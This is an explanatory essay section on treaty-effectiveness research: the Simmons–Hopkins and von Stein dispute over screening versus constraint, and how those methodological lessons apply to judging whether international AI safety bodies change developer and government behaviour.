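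Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign intending to comply, be tempted to break its promise in a later crisis, and hold back because it promised. They added that the treaty also deserves credit if a government lifts its restrictions early so that it can sign.

They also disputed the statistics. When they reran von Stein's model with the correlations set to zero, which assumes no hidden selection, the estimated first-year effect was about 14 points. With selection allowed, it was about 10. Most of the gap between 27 and 13 therefore came from other choices, especially how each model dealt with the time since a country's last restriction. They objected, too, that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable.

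Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar ones that did not. They could match 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. As a measure of political will, they compared whether countries had opened up to foreign capital and joined the world trade system. Signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, close to the original result. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries.

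Later work supports a position between the two. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren (2009) studied governments that changed political direction after signing and concluded that the commitment still held them back. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the data with a model that allows for unmeasured influences but makes less rigid assumptions than von Stein's. It found both screening and constraint. The constraint was smaller than Simmons first reported, but it lasted much longer. The legal promise therefore probably changed behaviour, but by much less than the raw gap of 50 points.

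### How an AI body could get too much credit

A difference between a body's members and non-members is no evidence that the body changed anything if the difference was just as large before the body existed. Suppose ten of the world's twenty leading developers join a body whose members must let outsiders test their models. A year later, nine of the ten members allow testing, compared with three of the ten non-members, a difference of 60 percentage points. If eight of the members and two of the non-members already allowed it before the body existed, the difference was 60 points then too, and one more developer in each group has started allowing it since.

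The Paris Call could also get undeserved credit, because several of its signatories had already accepted the EU's code of practice. If they report more incidents than companies that signed neither, little of the difference will be due to the Paris Call. Each member of the Network is represented by a government body that tests models, so comparing members with non-members would not show that joining makes countries test.

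The reply by Simmons and Hopkins also applies here. A government might have set up its institute to be invited, and a developer might start outside tests because it expects to join a body that requires them. Counting only what happens after signing would miss these effects. Dated documents would help identify them, such as a budget request that gives membership as the reason for hiring testers.

A body can also look less effective than it is. If it persuades the most careless developer to join, its members' average safety record gets worse, although it may do more good than a body made up only of careful developers. Better reporting causes a similar problem. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter, so governments could appear to be getting worse when they were not. Once he allowed for this, countries that had ratified the UN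 Convention against Torture had better records than those that had not. This casts some doubt on the harmful effects that the treaty review attributes to human rights agreements. An effective system for reporting AI incidents would also increase the number recorded, at least at first.

More data will not soon settle whether these bodies constrain their members. Simmons and Hopkins had 66 signings to study, and their estimate still had a very wide range. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen important developers, and most of the bodies are less than three years old. A change of leadership is a better test, as it was for Article VIII. If a new government or chief executive dislikes outside testing but continues it, and records show that membership was the reason, the body has probably constrained them.

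### Which results carry over to AI

AI bodies are most likely to repeat the success of trade and finance treaties where they control something that members want to buy or sell. When a country breaks a tariff agreement, exporters abroad are hurt, notice quickly and complain to their governments. That pressure is missing when a developer skips a safety test, because no foreign company loses a sale and nobody may be hurt for years. Schemes that make access to chips or markets depend on following safety rules are meant to create it, much as banks' fear of fines did for the FATF. But the review measured whether trade treaties achieved economic aims, so their success does not show that trade pressure would make models safer.

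Environmental treaties are closer to an agreement to slow an AI race, because each country bears the burden of its own restraint while all countries share the benefit. Their poor average results should lower expectations for a broad AI convention. But the analysis includes only five treaties, so it is weak evidence about how a convention designed like the ozone agreement would perform.

The human rights results are the most worrying comparison for promises about how governments use AI at home. A government that breaks such a promise harms mainly its own citizens, so other governments have little reason to retaliate, and signing earns praise immediately. A pledge not to use AI for repression would have the same weakness. Promises to warn other countries about dangerous models are different, because those countries have a direct interest in whether governments keep them.

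The large studies offer almost no evidence about agreements between the two most powerful countries. The treaty review covered only agreements with more than two members, so it left out New START, the Moscow hotline and every other agreement between two rivals. The organisations Gray studied all had at least three members and dealt with trade. The few famous cases are still most of the evidence relevant to an agreement between the United States and China.
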